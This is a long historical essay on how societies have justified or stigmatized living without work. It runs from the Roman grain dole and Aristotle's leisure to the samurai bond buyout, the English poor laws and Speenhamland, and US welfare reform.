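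Caesar drew up his list with the help of landlords, who reported on their tenants, and officials filled vacancies by lot. From then on, citizens living in Rome also needed a place on the list to receive free grain. The list was not a register of the poor, although some historians have thought that Caesar removed people who could support themselves. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feeding the City* estimates that recipients and their families in Augustan Rome numbered 520,000, roughly half to two-thirds of the population. It counts another 50,000 to 150,000 poor people and recent migrants separately. A shopkeeper on the list could therefore receive free grain while a hungry newcomer did not.

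### Did the grain buy off the Roman people?

In the early second century AD, the satirist Juvenal complained that the Roman people, who had once handed out military commands and high office, now wanted only "bread and circuses." Readers often take him to mean that the people traded their political rights for food and entertainment.

The dates do not fit that reading. Romans had cheap or free grain, with interruptions, for more than seventy years while they were still voting in fiercely contested elections. They had voted for the grain themselves, when a popular assembly passed Gracchus' law. Generals then ended the Republic in a series of civil wars, and in AD 14 the emperor Tiberius moved the election of senior officials from the people to the Senate. Juvenal himself wrote that the people's indifference began when they no longer had votes to sell.

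The grain distributions continued for another four centuries, even though the recipients had lost their vote. In the third century the emperors replaced the grain with bread and added olive oil, then pork and wine.

The grain more plausibly helped emperors keep power once they had it. The historian Tacitus wrote that Augustus won over the soldiers with gifts and the people with cheap grain. This is co-optation, or giving possible opponents benefits so that they acquiesce, and rulers of oil monarchies face the same suspicion today. The emperor Tiberius told the Senate in AD 22 that neglecting the grain supply would ruin the state. But nobody knows how the Roman people would have behaved without the grain, and an emperor with loyal troops might have survived anyway.

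Romans also kept some influence over the food supply. They could no longer choose their rulers, but they could frighten them into keeping the city fed. During a shortage in AD 51, a crowd in the Forum pelted the emperor Claudius with crusts of bread. He escaped into the palace and afterward offered rewards to merchants who would risk shipping grain in winter.

### Who bore the cost

Slaves dug much of the silver at Laurion. Xenophon wrote in *Ways and Means*, a pamphlet from the 350s BC, that the general Nicias owned a thousand of them and hired them out to a contractor for an obol a day each. The contractor had to replace any he lost, so Nicias' income stayed the same when slaves died.

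Athens also took money from its allies. Aristotle says that their tribute, together with taxes, maintained more than 20,000 people, most of them jurors, soldiers, sailors and officials. The Old Oligarch says that Athens also made the allies bring their lawsuits to Athenian courts, where their deposits helped to fund the jurors' pay. He claims that ordinary Athenians wanted the allies to keep only enough to survive and go on working. He was hostile to the democracy, but the allies did pay tribute. Civic pay did not depend entirely on that tribute, since Athens introduced pay for attending the assembly after losing its empire in 404 BC.

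Xenophon wanted to support the citizens without relying on allies. He complained that Athenian leaders used the poverty of the masses to excuse injustice. He proposed that the state buy slaves for the mines, as Nicias had, until it owned three for every citizen. Each slave would earn an obol a day, and three obols were just enough to maintain one citizen. Powell, in a thesis on the plan, rejects as untenable some readers' view that these slaves would have lived fairly independent lives. Athens never adopted the plan.

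Rome's provinces bore most of the cost. Sicily and Sardinia owed a tenth of their harvest in tax, and Egypt became a major supplier after Augustus annexed it. Gracchus showed some concern for provincials when he persuaded the Senate to pay Spanish cities for grain that a governor had sent to Rome. But his own law depended on a regular supply of grain that the state collected as tax.

Rome needed more grain as the number of recipients grew. Five modii a month for 200,000 people came to 12 million modii a year, four times the ordinary Sicilian tithe in Cicero's day. Around AD 439 the Vandals, a Germanic people, conquered the North African provinces that had become one of Rome's main sources of grain. The western emperors could not replace that grain, and the distributions shrank along with the city's population.

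## How did aristocracies and warrior classes defend living without work?

Unlike most Athenian and Roman citizens, aristocrats and hereditary warriors often did not have to earn a living, because farmers supported them through rents, dues and taxes. Their defenders usually said that some people had to be free from ordinary work in order to govern, pray or fight. In several countries this freedom also brought political power, because lawmakers trusted people who lived off their own property more than people who depended on an employer.

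### Leisure to govern

In *Politics*, Aristotle excluded craftsmen, shopkeepers and farmers from citizenship in the best possible city, because he thought citizens needed leisure to become good and to carry out their political duties. Citizens would own the land, and slaves or foreign serfs would work it for them. Instead of earning a living, citizens would fight when young, govern in middle age and serve as priests in old age.

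Aristotle distinguished leisure from rest. Workers rest so that they can work again, while leisure is time for things worth doing for their own sake, such as music and philosophy. He thought people had to learn how to use leisure. Spartan citizens lived on the produce of serfs and trained for war, but in his view nobody had taught them how to live in peace. He wrote that such military states lose their edge in peacetime "like unused iron."

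Aristotle openly acknowledged that masters' leisure depended on the labor of slaves. If shuttles could weave by themselves, he wrote, masters would have no need of slaves. Since they could not, he defended slavery by claiming that some people are slaves by nature.

Even if politics requires leisure, that doesn't mean the same people should always have it. Athens gave many citizens a little leisure by paying them for jury service. Aristotle objected that manual work itself spoils a person's character and judgment. But Athenian craftsmen voted and sat on juries for most of two centuries, and it would be hard to show that they governed worse than the leisured citizens of Sparta.

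### Those who pray, fight and work

Medieval churchmen put more weight on exchange. In the 1020s Adalbero, bishop of Laon in northern France, wrote a poem for King Robert II that divided Christians into those who pray, those who fight and those who work. Peasants fed the other two orders, knights protected everyone, and priests sought God's favor for everyone. This argument treats protection and prayer as contributions made in return for food. Adalbero acknowledged that peasants had a hard life. He wrote that no free man could live without serfs, and that serfs feed the lord who claims to feed them.

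Peasants could not refuse to support nobles in exchange for protection, and the armed men they needed protection from were often knights. Still, the bargain gave people a standard for judging a nobleman, since one who neither fought nor protected anybody was not keeping his side. French nobles later justified not paying the *taille*, the main direct tax, by saying that they paid in blood through military service.

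Under French law, a noble who kept a shop or worked with his hands could lose his rank, and his tax exemption with it. A poor noble family therefore had good reason to keep living on dues even when trade would have paid better.

### Independent voters

In England the best-known defense concerned voting. In *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, whose first volume appeared in 1765, the jurist Blackstone held that every free agent ought to be, in some measure, his own governor, but he did not think everyone was a free agent. Very poor people, he explained, were thought "to have no will of their own" because they would sell their votes or cast them as a landlord or employer told them to. Giving them the vote would therefore give extra votes to the rich.

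To vote for a county's members of Parliament, a man had to hold land worth forty shillings (£2) a year, either outright or for life. According to Blackstone, Parliament chose that sum in the fifteenth century because a man with that much land could, with some work, support himself and be independent. He estimated that this took £20 by his own time. Parliament had never raised the figure, so many voters did work for a living. Members themselves needed far more, £600 a year from land for a county seat and £300 for a town seat. They also received no salary, so in practice a man needed unearned income to sit in Parliament. Parliament later used similar reasoning about independence to keep paupers from voting.

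Blackstone's argument was more about who could take away a person's income than about work. No minister could easily take a landowner's estate, but the king could stop a pension whenever he liked. Blackstone noted that the law barred people with such pensions from the House of Commons. By this standard, people who live on government payments are among the least independent citizens, even if the payments are generous.

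He also conceded that if everyone could be expected to vote freely, every member of the community, however poor, should have a vote. A century later, in 1872, Parliament introduced the secret ballot, which made it much harder for a landlord to find out how his tenants had voted. This gave Parliament a way to protect dependent voters instead of excluding them.

Landowners who praised independence for themselves often recommended hard work to everyone else. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, in a passage quoted in *Post-Work* (2026), argued that their wish for comfortable idleness was the source of the "gospel of work." But he also credited the leisured classes with producing nearly all of what we call civilization, including the arts and sciences, a contribution their own political theories mostly left out. He considered this system wasteful, because the class that produced one Charles Darwin,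 who lived on family money, also produced tens of thousands of country gentlemen who never thought about anything more intelligent than fox-hunting.

### Why people admired those who did not work

None of these arguments explains why idleness itself should bring respect, but the American economist Veblen proposed an explanation in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). People respect wealth, he argued, and judge their own by comparing it with their neighbors'. Since others can respect only the wealth they know about, a rich person has to show it. One way, which Veblen called conspicuous leisure, is to avoid useful work, because only someone who can live without earning can avoid it entirely. A man who mends his own roof might be doing so because he can't afford a roofer.

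A gentleman also needs evidence that he was at leisure when no one was watching. Veblen's examples include knowledge of dead languages, elaborate manners and skill in breeding dogs or racehorses. Because these take years to acquire and bring in little or no money, they show that he had time to spare.

A rich man has only twenty-four hours a day in which to display his wealth through his own idleness, but he can display more of it by paying other people to be idle. A footman who stands in a hall all afternoon displays his master's wealth, and so does a wife who does no paid work. Veblen called this vicarious leisure. He treated a footman's expensive uniform and large servants' quarters as consumption on the master's behalf.

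Conspicuous consumption, or spending meant to be seen, became more important as people moved to cities. Neighbors in a village know who works and who doesn't, but most people who pass a man on a city street will never learn how he spends his days and can only see his coat and his carriage. Veblen thought that leisure and consumption both displayed wealth through waste, leisure by wasting time and consumption by wasting goods.

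In Veblen's account, aristocrats fought, governed, hunted and held high positions in the church, and these activities were honorable because they were not productive labor. He told a story about a French king who sat too close to a fire and let it roast him to death because the servant whose job was to move his chair was away. The story is surely a legend, and Veblen relied heavily on anecdotes of this kind. But his theory does make sense of the French rule against nobles keeping shops. If a few nobles had opened shops, people could no longer have taken a title as proof that its holder did not need to work.

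Leisure can signal wealth only if most people can't afford it and it looks like a choice. A beggar does no productive work either, but nobody takes that as a sign of wealth. In some circles today, people respect being busy more than being idle, so the admiration for idleness that Veblen described is not universal.

### French nobles without duties

Veblen's theory does not explain why people may come to hate a leisured class they once admired. Tocqueville tried to explain this for the French nobility in *The State of Society in France Before the Revolution of 1789*, first published in 1856. He began by asking why peasants rose against their lords in France, where they had long been free to move and trade, and many owned land. In much of Germany in the 1780s, peasants still could not leave the estate or marry without their lord's permission, and in some places they owed him three days' labor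 a week.

Tocqueville gave two main reasons. The first was that French peasants had become landowners. A tenant could subtract a tithe or a fixed charge from the rent he was willing to pay, so most of the burden fell on his landlord, but a peasant who owned his field bore the charge himself. He also had to pay the local lord a fee when he bought the field, a twelfth of the price under the custom of Paris. Afterward he might have to grind his grain at the lord's mill, press his grapes in the lord's winepress, pay the lord's tolls and let the lord's game eat his crops.

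The second reason was that the lords no longer governed. In the Middle Ages, Tocqueville wrote, people put up with the nobles' privileges because nobles kept order, administered justice and helped the weak. By the eighteenth century, officials chosen by the peasants or by the king's representative assessed taxes, repaired the church and built schools, and the lord did not supervise them. Royal officials told their subordinates to treat him as merely the "principal inhabitant" of the parish. Many lords still had their own courts, but they valued them mainly for the income. The peasant was therefore paying neighbors who had hardly more to do with the government than he did.

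Tocqueville contrasted France mainly with England, where many of the same charges survived. He claimed that people there scarcely noticed them, because the landowners who collected them also governed the country. In his account, the English aristocracy had accepted the heaviest taxes so that it could govern, while French nobles had kept their tax exemption as a consolation for losing power. This overstates how much of the tax burden the English aristocracy carried, because by the late eighteenth century most British revenue came from customs and excise duties, including taxes on beer, salt and candles, which the poor paid too.

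Tocqueville found some new evidence in the archives. He compared village tax returns from 1790 with later ones and found that, before the Revolution sold off church and noble estates, there were already at least half as many landowners as in his own day. He also noted that revolutionary ideas spread fastest in the parts of Germany along the Rhine where peasants owned land. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Rhineland borders France and French armies occupied it.

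Later historians have accepted part of his explanation. John Markoff, in *The Abolition of Feudalism* (1996), studied the lists of grievances that French communities drew up in the spring of 1789. Peasants tended to ask for taxes to be made fairer but for payments to lords to be abolished, which is roughly what we would expect if they judged a charge by whether they got anything in return. But historians also find that the dues were much heavier in some regions than in others, and that bread prices and royal taxes mattered a great deal in 1789. Nobles also still had public functions, supplying most army officers, senior judges and provincial administrators, though a peasant who knew the mill's noble owner very well might never meet the nobleman who governed his province.

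In July 1789 peasants in many regions attacked manor houses and burned the records of what they owed. On the night of August 4, nobles in the new National Assembly renounced their privileges. The Assembly ended serfdom without compensation but expected peasants to buy their way out of many other dues, at twenty times the yearly value of dues paid in money and twenty-five times the yearly value of dues paid in crops. Most peasants did not pay. In 1793 the revolutionary government abolished the remaining feudal dues without compensation.

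### Samurai in two centuries of peace

Japan's samurai lost their original function as warriors long before they lost their income. *Making reform and stability compatible with each other* (Yamada, 2021) describes how regional lords in the late sixteenth century moved their samurai from the countryside into towns and began collecting taxes directly from the villages. The samurai no longer had land and depended on stipends. The civil wars ended early in the seventeenth century, and for more than two hundred years most samurai had no war to fight. The lords turned their armies into civil services, which kept the old military ranks and had far more people than they needed.

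The seventeenth-century samurai scholar Yamaga Sokō wrote that a samurai eats without growing food and uses tools without making them, and would be an idler if he performed no function. He concluded that the samurai's function was to live by loyalty and duty, and so to set an example to farmers, craftsmen and merchants, who were too busy to devote themselves to these virtues. This resembles Aristotle's view that virtue requires leisure. But Yamaga presented the samurai's virtue as a service to the other classes, which gave them grounds to complain if they did not receive it.

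Many samurai also worked as officials, and a lord could pay them separately for their rank and their work. Sakeda and Akita's *The Samurai Disestablished* describes the finances of Abei Matanojō, chief fiscal officer of Nihonmatsu, a domain in northern Japan. He received 65 koku of rice a year (a koku is about 180 liters) for his hereditary rank and another 35 for doing his job. He would have received nearly two-thirds of his official income even without a post.

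The system was expensive. Yamada reports that before 1871, more than three-quarters of the domains owed more than a year's revenue. Lords could not take much more from farmers, because the farmers would move to a neighboring domain. Many lords cut stipends instead, and some poorer samurai families made umbrellas or did other piecework at home. These families had rank but little leisure, which is not what one would expect from Veblen's theory.

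### From stipends to bonds

In 1868 a group of mostly low-ranking samurai overthrew the shogun, Japan's military ruler, and set up a new government under the emperor Meiji. Three years later the government abolished the domains and took over the stipends they had paid to samurai, whose families made up about five percent of the population. Basco and Tang, in *The Samurai Bond*, estimate that the stipends took a quarter to a third of government spending in the 1870s. *Documents Relative to the Passing of the Old Regime, 1869-1870* gives nearly 30 percent of revenue for 1876, and the Samurai Archives wiki, citing a history by Andrew Gordon, gives up to half of revenue around 1873. Even at the lowest estimate, the stipends were a heavy burden for a government that wanted to build railways and a modern army.

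The government let samurai go without their swords in 1871 and take up farming or trade in 1872, and it began conscripting commoners into the army in 1873. That December, it offered samurai with small stipends six years' worth of income, half in cash and half in bonds, if they gave up their stipends for good. It extended the offer to all samurai in 1874. About 95,000 accepted within three years, according to Sakeda and Akita.

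Matanojō's son, Abei Iwane, was among those who wanted to accept, but the governor of his prefecture kept delaying, apparently to protect the local samurai, 80 to 90 percent of whom preferred to keep their stipends. Abei, who was asking to give up his own income, wrote the governor a furious letter. He argued that the government collected taxes to protect all the people and had no right to spend them on one class. He also made the reciprocity objection, writing that a person who receives "an unearned income for even one day" deprives someone else of a day's labor.

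Abei also thought that samurai who gave up their stipends would gain the right to argue with the government. His reasoning resembles Blackstone's, since a stipend made its holder dependent on the state. Abei later won election to Japan's first parliament and became vice-president of its lower house. But he was unusual, as many other samurai expected to keep both their stipends and the respect they received.

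In August 1876 the government made the exchange compulsory. Every remaining stipend became a bond, on much better terms for small stipends than for large ones. The table gives part of the scale that Basco and Tang reproduce. The last column is the product of the two before it and shows how much of the old income the interest replaced.

| Yearly stipend, in yen | Value of bond, in years of stipend | Interest rate | Interest as share of old stipend |
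|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 14 | 7% | 98% |
| 50 to 75 | 12 | 7% | 84% |
| 100 to 150 | 11 | 6% | 66% |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 7.5 | 5% | 37.5% |
| 70,000 or more | 5 | 5% | 25% |

By the early 1870s, Abei Iwane of Nihonmatsu had a stipend of 16 koku of rice, worth about 55 yen a year at the average local price for 1872 to 1874. In 1876 a household with that stipend would have received a bond for 662 yen, paying about 46 yen a year, or 9 yen less than the rice was worth. Abei's family had already suffered a much bigger loss, because his father had received 65 koku before the new government severely cut stipends in domains that had fought against it. A household with 16 koku that had taken the earlier voluntary offer would have done worse than one that received the 1876 bond, with only 331 yen in cash and bonds.

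The bond also differed from the stipend in ways the table does not show. The stipend had been set in rice and was supposed to last forever. The bond paid a fixed sum of interest in yen, and prices rose sharply over the next few years. The government could also end the interest by paying off the bond, and it had redeemed all the 7 percent bonds by 1891. But the family could eventually sell the bond or invest it, because their income from rank had been replaced with ordinary property that anyone might own.

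Former lords remained wealthy under the sliding scale. A lord whose stipend had been 100,000 yen a year still received 25,000, more than five hundred times the interest paid to the household in Nihonmatsu. Many former samurai put their bonds into the new national banks, and by 1879 samurai and nobles had supplied 76 percent of those banks' capital. Others lost everything in speculation. In 1882 a government inspector reported that most of the former samurai in Ishikawa prefecture did not work and were going hungry.

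### The Satsuma Rebellion

Some samurai fought back. Three small risings broke out in western Japan in October 1876, the first with about two hundred men, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. The largest revolt began the following February in Satsuma, the southern domain that had done most to put the new government in power. The revolt's leader, Saigō Takamori, had been one of the heroes of 1868.

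Besides the stipends, the rebels resented the government for banning the wearing of swords and giving the warriors' military role to commoners. An account of the war by Kagoshima Prefecture, which covers the former domain, gives a more immediate cause. Fearing a revolt, officials tried to remove gunpowder from a local depot and close the school Saigō had founded for young samurai, and some of his students attacked the depot.

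More than 30,000 former samurai joined the rebel army. Weapons and Warfare reports that the government sent 65,000 soldiers, of whom 6,000 died, and spent 42 million yen. The cost was more than three years' interest on the samurai bonds. Most of the soldiers were conscripts, though the government also hired 7,000 former samurai as auxiliary police. The rebels ran so short of supplies that they melted down spent bullets to cast new ones, according to a museum text from Japan's land and transport ministry. Government troops defeated the last of them in September 1877.

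Most samurai stayed out of the revolt, which Yamada attributes partly to jobs. By one estimate, the new state employed about 30 percent of former samurai, who at first held nearly 80 percent of all public posts. Others became teachers or borrowed from the government to start businesses, although fewer than half of the state-supported projects in one survey succeeded. Yamada distinguishes this policy from ordinary co-optation because it gave the most capable members of the old elite useful work instead of paying them to keep quiet. It also deprived potential rebels of many people who might have led them. Conscription mattered at least as much, because a government that still relied on samurai soldiers would have had trouble using them to enforce the loss of their own stipends.

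### China's bannermen

China's Qing dynasty supported its hereditary soldiers, called bannermen, until it fell. They belonged to the Eight Banners, the military divisions with which the Manchus, a people from northeast of China, conquered Beijing in 1644. Afterward the dynasty stationed bannermen and their families in the capital and in walled quarters of other cities. It paid the soldiers in silver and grain and forbade them to take up trades, so that they would stay ready for war.

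The rule eventually impoverished the banner families. Their number grew much faster than the number of paid posts, and a young man who could not get a post was not supposed to earn a living any other way. A household with one soldier's pay might have to support several grown sons. Families borrowed against future pay and pawned their weapons. Emperors sometimes cleared the debts, but families fell into debt again. In the 1750s the Qianlong emperor kept the system going by moving many bannermen of Chinese descent out of the banners and giving their posts to Manchus.

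In the 1860s the court finally allowed bannermen to leave and find other work, but few did. By then they had little experience of any trade, and leaving meant giving up the chance of a paid post. During the revolution of 1911, rebels massacred Manchus in several cities. The new republic promised to keep paying the banner stipends until it found the recipients another livelihood. But it paid them irregularly, and the payments dwindled and then stopped in the 1920s.

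### Why the payments ended when they did

Warrior classes kept their incomes long after they lost their function. Samurai kept their stipends for more than two centuries after the civil wars, and China's court paid bannermen for half a century after it came to rely on other troops to put down the great rebellions of the 1850s and 1860s. But once these groups no longer did what they were paid for, outsiders had little reason to defend the payments. Japanese commoners did not rise to save the stipends, and even some samurai, like Abei, found them hard to justify.

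Cost explains more in Japan than elsewhere. Abolishing the domains put all the stipends on one budget, and the ministers in charge badly wanted the money for other things. But a government that finds a payment too expensive can reduce it, as Japanese lords did for generations. In France, peasants paid the feudal dues, not the treasury. The nobles' tax exemptions added to the royal deficit, which forced the king to summon a national assembly, but it was the peasants who refused to pay the lords.

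Loss of armed power best fits the timing of when these classes lost income. Japan's government assembled troops in Tokyo before it abolished the domains in 1871, and it had a conscript army for three years before it made the bond exchange compulsory. French nobles no longer had private armies, and in the summer of 1789 they could not count on the king's. Bannermen lost the dynasty that protected them after newer, mostly Chinese regiments mutinied in 1911.

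England is the exception. Its great landowners had also given up their private armies long before, yet they kept their estates. They controlled Parliament and the local courts, so nobody could abolish their income without their consent. These incomes therefore seem to have become vulnerable when the recipients lost the power to block change, whether that power came from weapons or from seats in a legislature. The French nobles Tocqueville described had lost both kinds of power by the end of 1789.

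Power also affected how much compensation each group received. The French nobles were promised by far the best terms, twenty to twenty-five years' income compared with five to fourteen for the samurai. But the money was to come from the peasants, who had just shown that they could not be forced to pay. The samurai held bonds from a government that wanted investors to trust it, and it redeemed the last of these bonds in 1906.

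## Why has poor relief carried a stigma that other unearned income has not?

Poor relief is aid that people receive because officials judge them to be in need, often with conditions attached. An English landowner and an English pauper both lived on other people's work, but neighbors respected the landowner and looked down on the pauper. One reason is that the landowner's rent came to him under property law, while the pauper had to ask officials for help and show that he could not support himself. Lawmakers also made relief shameful on purpose because they believed that people would stop working if they could live comfortably on it.

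### A guaranteed income in 1795

From the reign of Elizabeth I, English parishes had to support their own poor. They taxed the occupiers of land and houses and helped the old, the sick, widows, orphans and the unemployed. Boyer's *English Poor Laws* quotes another historian's description of the system as "a welfare state in miniature."

In 1795, after poor harvests and two years of war with France, bread became so expensive that many laborers with full-time jobs could not feed their families. On May 6 the magistrates of Berkshire met at an inn in Speenhamland and passed a resolution, which the Victorian Web reproduces. They declined to fix wages by law but urged farmers to raise them. They also promised that parishes would bring the income of "every poor and industrious man" up to a level that depended on the price of bread and the size of his family.

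| Household | Weekly income when the loaf cost 1s | When it cost 1s 4d |
|---|---|---|
| Single man | 3s | 4s |
| Married couple | 4s 6d | 5s 10d |
| Couple with two children | 7s 6d | 9s 6d |

Under the Speenhamland system, a married man with two children who earned 8 shillings a week would get nothing from the parish while bread was cheap. When the loaf reached 1s 4d, he would get 1s 6d. If he then earned another shilling, the parish could cut his allowance by the same amount, leaving him no better off. Economists would call this a marginal tax rate of 100 percent, and most later criticism of the system starts from this effect.

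### The commissioners' case against relief

Critics had long attacked the poor laws. The clergyman Joseph Townsend wrote in 1786 that it was "only hunger which can spur and goad" the poor to work. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that child allowances encouraged laborers to marry early and have children they could not support. Meanwhile, the cost of relief per person in the population more than doubled between 1749 and 1801. In 1830 farm laborers across southern England rioted and smashed threshing machines, and two years later the government appointed a royal commission on the poor laws.

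The economist Nassau Senior and the reformer Edwin Chadwick wrote much of the *Poor Law Commissioners' Report of 1834*. In it, Senior asked what reason a man had to be skillful, honest or diligent if he received ten shillings every Saturday because there were five people in his family. The commissioners collected hundreds of stories to show that he had none. At Eastbourne, for example, four healthy young men who were getting 12 to 14 shillings a week from the parish refused to thresh corn for 2s 6d and a quart of ale a day. Six days of threshing would have paid 15 shillings, which was only one to three shillings more than they got from the parish, plus the ale.

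The commissioners' most alarming example was Cholesbury, a village in Buckinghamshire where the poor rate rose until the landlords gave up their rents and the farmers gave up their farms. The commissioners admitted they had found no other parish in this state, but they expected more to follow.

The commissioners wanted to keep relief because they accepted that people would not tolerate letting anyone starve. But they wanted to limit it to the indigent, meaning those who could not work or could not earn a living by it. They distinguished indigence from poverty, which was the state of anyone who had to work in order to live. Since officials could not easily tell who was indigent, the commissioners proposed making relief so unattractive that nobody else would want it. A pauper's situation had to be less "eligible," meaning less desirable, than that of the lowest-paid independent laborer. The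 extract in The Peel Web's *Principles of a sound system of Poor Relief* calls anything more generous "a bounty on indolence and vice."

Parliament adopted the principle in the Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834, under which able-bodied applicants were supposed to enter a workhouse to get relief. The commissioners had noticed that workhouse food was usually better than what laborers ate at home, and it would have been hard to make it much worse without starving people. Workhouses instead deterred applicants by separating husbands from wives, putting inmates in uniform and keeping them to a dull routine. *Workhouse labour, less eligibility and the new poor law* (Darwen, 2026) describes compulsory work, such as breaking stones, as a crucial part of the plan.

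In 1842, supporting a pauper in a workhouse cost 63 percent more than supporting one at home. The workhouse policy could therefore save money only if enough people were too proud or too frightened to apply. To that extent, stigma took the place of investigating whether each applicant could find work.

### Were the commissioners right?

Historians accepted most of the commissioners' account for more than a century. Even Marx and Engels agreed that relief had impoverished farm laborers, although they blamed farmers, who could cut wages and leave the parish to make up the difference. The economist Mark Blaug challenged this view in *The Myth of the Old Poor Law and the Making of the New* (1963). A year later, in *The Poor Law Report Reexamined*, he concluded that the evidence did not suggest the old system had made laborers less efficient, lowered their wages or reduced rents. He saw the system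 as a way of coping with unemployment and very low pay in a part of the country that was falling behind industrial areas.

Later research mostly supports him. Block and Somers (2003), in *In the Shadow of Speenhamland*, drew together forty years of it and found three main problems with the old story:

- Few parishes used the bread scale for long. One historian checked sixteen parishes in Berkshire itself and found none that used it.
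- Spending on relief rose and fell with the price of wheat, even in parishes without the scale. If allowances had been addictive, as the commissioners thought, spending should have stayed high when bread became cheap again.
- Farm output did not collapse. Wheat production roughly doubled between 1811 and 1834, while the number of men working in agriculture grew by about 8 percent between 1811 and 1831.

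The commissioners had also heard mainly from clergymen and parish officers, and hardly ever from anyone on relief. Block and Somers do not dismiss every complaint. Some parishes sent unemployed men round the local farms at public expense, and these men may well have worked badly, since they had no prospect of a proper job and little fear of losing the one they had. But that is a problem with make-work schemes, and it is weak evidence about men who had ordinary jobs.

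Clark and Page (2008), in *Welfare Reform, 1834*, used rents to measure the cost of the old system. As with the French tithe, much of the poor rate ultimately fell on landowners, through lower rents. If relief only moved money from landowners to the poor, each £1 cut from the rate should have raised rents by £1. If relief also made laborers lazy and discouraged investment, rents should have risen by more than £1, because farmers would have gained better workers as well as lower taxes. Clark and Page could compare parishes because the 1834 reform affected some much more than others. Parishes that had been spending more than 60 pence a head, in modern decimal money, cut their average from £1.07 to £0.68, while spending in the other parishes hardly changed.

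Across 2,207 rural parishes, Clark and Page estimated that £1 saved in poor rates raised rents by only about £0.25. They think relief had been standing in for wages, so farmers had to pay more when the parish paid less. Without adjustments for such things as county and population density, the same technique gives about £1.04, which would make relief simply a transfer from landowners to the poor. Neither estimate seems large enough to support the commissioners' claim that relief was ruinous. The size of the cut also had no detectable effect on a parish's population, so the reform did not drive surplus laborers out of the villages. In the published version, Clark and Page (2019) concluded that there was no evidence for any of the alleged costs.

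One part of Malthus's argument has held up better, since Boyer found in a separate study that child allowances raised birth rates in the southeast.

Green, Mesevage and colleagues estimate in *The new poor law and the health of the population of England and Wales* (2026) that the cuts to poor relief raised deaths among children aged one to four by 8 to 10 percent and shortened rural life expectancy at birth by 2 to 4 percent. Melander and Miotto found that crime rose most in the counties with the largest cuts, according to the University of Warwick's *The impact of welfare reforms* (2025).

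### Relief and the vote

Paupers also lost political rights. After the Reform Act of 1832, a man who had received poor relief in the previous year could not vote in an English borough, as History of Parliament's *Who could vote?* (2026) explains. Blackstone had worried that the very poor would vote as they were told. In 1861 John Stuart Mill, who favored votes for women and for most working men, wanted to exclude paupers because he feared they would vote in their own interest. He argued that someone who could not support himself had no claim to help himself to other people's money.

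Parliament relaxed, one group at a time, the rule that people who received poor relief lost the vote. From 1885, people who had received only medical care from the poor law kept it, according to Higginbotham's *Poor Relief Disfranchisement*. In 1908 Parliament created an old-age pension of up to five shillings a week for poor people over seventy. The pension was means-tested and required no contributions, so in economic terms it closely resembled poor relief. But pensioners collected it at the post office, and the act stated that receiving it would not disqualify them from voting. A minister confirmed in 1910 that they would keep the vote even if local rates paid part of the cost (Hansard 1910). Poor old people could therefore receive public money with much less shame when a different office paid it under a different name.

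Parliament stopped excluding paupers from voting in 1918, though the House of Lords tried to keep the exclusion for local elections. In 1927 the poor-law guardians of Bradford, with support from Cardiff's, asked the government to bar people on relief from voting again "in the interests of public probity," according to Hansard (1927).

Several American states barred paupers from voting just as they were extending the vote to men without property. Massachusetts did both in 1821 and kept the ban on paupers in its constitution until 1972. New Jersey's constitution of 1844 listed paupers with people convicted of bribery, perjury or theft. As late as 1934, in the middle of the Depression, fourteen state constitutions still barred people on relief from voting, although officials often ignored the rule.

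Denmark's constitution of 1849 guaranteed support to anyone who could not support himself, but people who accepted it lost other rights, according to danmarkshistorien.dk's *Fattighjælp og tab af rettigheder 1849-1933*. In 1891 Parliament created separate support for old people it called "worthy," provided they had stayed off poor relief for ten years, and recipients kept the vote. The constitution of 1915 extended the vote to women and servants but still not to everyone on poor relief, and Denmark did not seriously dismantle these penalties until 1933.

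*Suffering from Suffrage* (2021), which compares England, Denmark, Norway and Prussia, offers an explanation for this pattern. In countries that already had tax-funded relief, giving more people the vote at first reduced spending on the poor. One way to reduce it was to take rights away from people who accepted relief. The cuts would make sense if the new voters were mostly small farmers and shopkeepers, who paid the taxes that funded relief but hoped never to need it.

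### Pensions and welfare in the United States

The United States built the same division into its welfare system in 1935. The Social Security Act created a retirement pension funded by a payroll tax and helped states support poor children whose fathers were absent, dead or disabled. President Franklin Roosevelt said privately that the payroll tax was meant to give workers a "legal, moral, and political right" to their pensions, so that no politician could ever scrap the program.

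Workers' moral and political claims to Social Security have proved stronger than their legal claim. In 1960 the Supreme Court ruled, in *Flemming v. Nestor*, that workers do not own their future benefits and that Congress may change them. Benefits can also bear little relation to contributions. Ida May Fuller, a retired legal secretary in Vermont who received the first monthly check in 1940, had paid $24.75 in payroll taxes. She lived to be a hundred and drew $22,888.92. Most of that was in effect a gift from younger workers, but nobody treated her as a pauper.

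Congress sharpened the contrast in 1939, when it added benefits for the widows and children of insured workers. A widow with small children could now get a Social Security check, while a woman whose husband had deserted her, or who had never married, had to apply for "welfare," and in some states caseworkers searched her home for signs of a man. Both women were out of work and raising children, but they differed in a man's work record and, in the eyes of many voters, in their own behavior. Race mattered too. The 1935 pension left out farm and domestic workers, who included most Black workers, and by the 1960s many white Americans thought of welfare as a program for Black families. Martin Gilens, in *Why Americans Hate Welfare* (1999), found that the belief that Black people are lazy was one of the strongest predictors of white opposition to it.

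In 1969 President Richard Nixon proposed replacing welfare with a guaranteed minimum, the Family Assistance Plan. A family of four with no income would have received $1,600 a year. It could earn $720 without losing any aid, and would then lose 50 cents of aid for each additional dollar until aid ended at $3,920 in earnings. Unlike the Speenhamland laborer, a parent who earned more would always have had more to live on. Nixon included a work requirement and denied that the plan was a guaranteed income.

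Speenhamland still hindered Nixon's plan. Martin Anderson, a White House aide, circulated a memo of extracts from Karl Polanyi's 1944 book *The Great Transformation*, which blamed the Berkshire scale for impoverishing the laborers it was meant to help. Block and Somers recount that Nixon had his staff look into whether Polanyi was right. The House passed the plan twice, but the Senate never did. Conservatives thought it would discourage work, and the National Welfare Rights Organization, which represented mothers on welfare, thought $1,600 was far too little.

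In 1972 Congress dropped the plan for families but kept another part of the same bill, a guaranteed income for poor people who were old, blind or disabled. Many recipients had never paid enough into Social Security to get a pension they could live on. Evidently legislators would support a guaranteed income for people they did not expect to work.

Anderson and other conservatives kept citing Speenhamland against welfare for the next two decades. In 1996 Congress and President Bill Clinton ended poor families' entitlement to cash aid. States now received fixed grants, recipients had to work within two years, and most could receive federally funded aid for a lifetime total of only five years. For every 100 families with children in poverty, 68 families received cash aid in 1996 and about 21 did in 2020.

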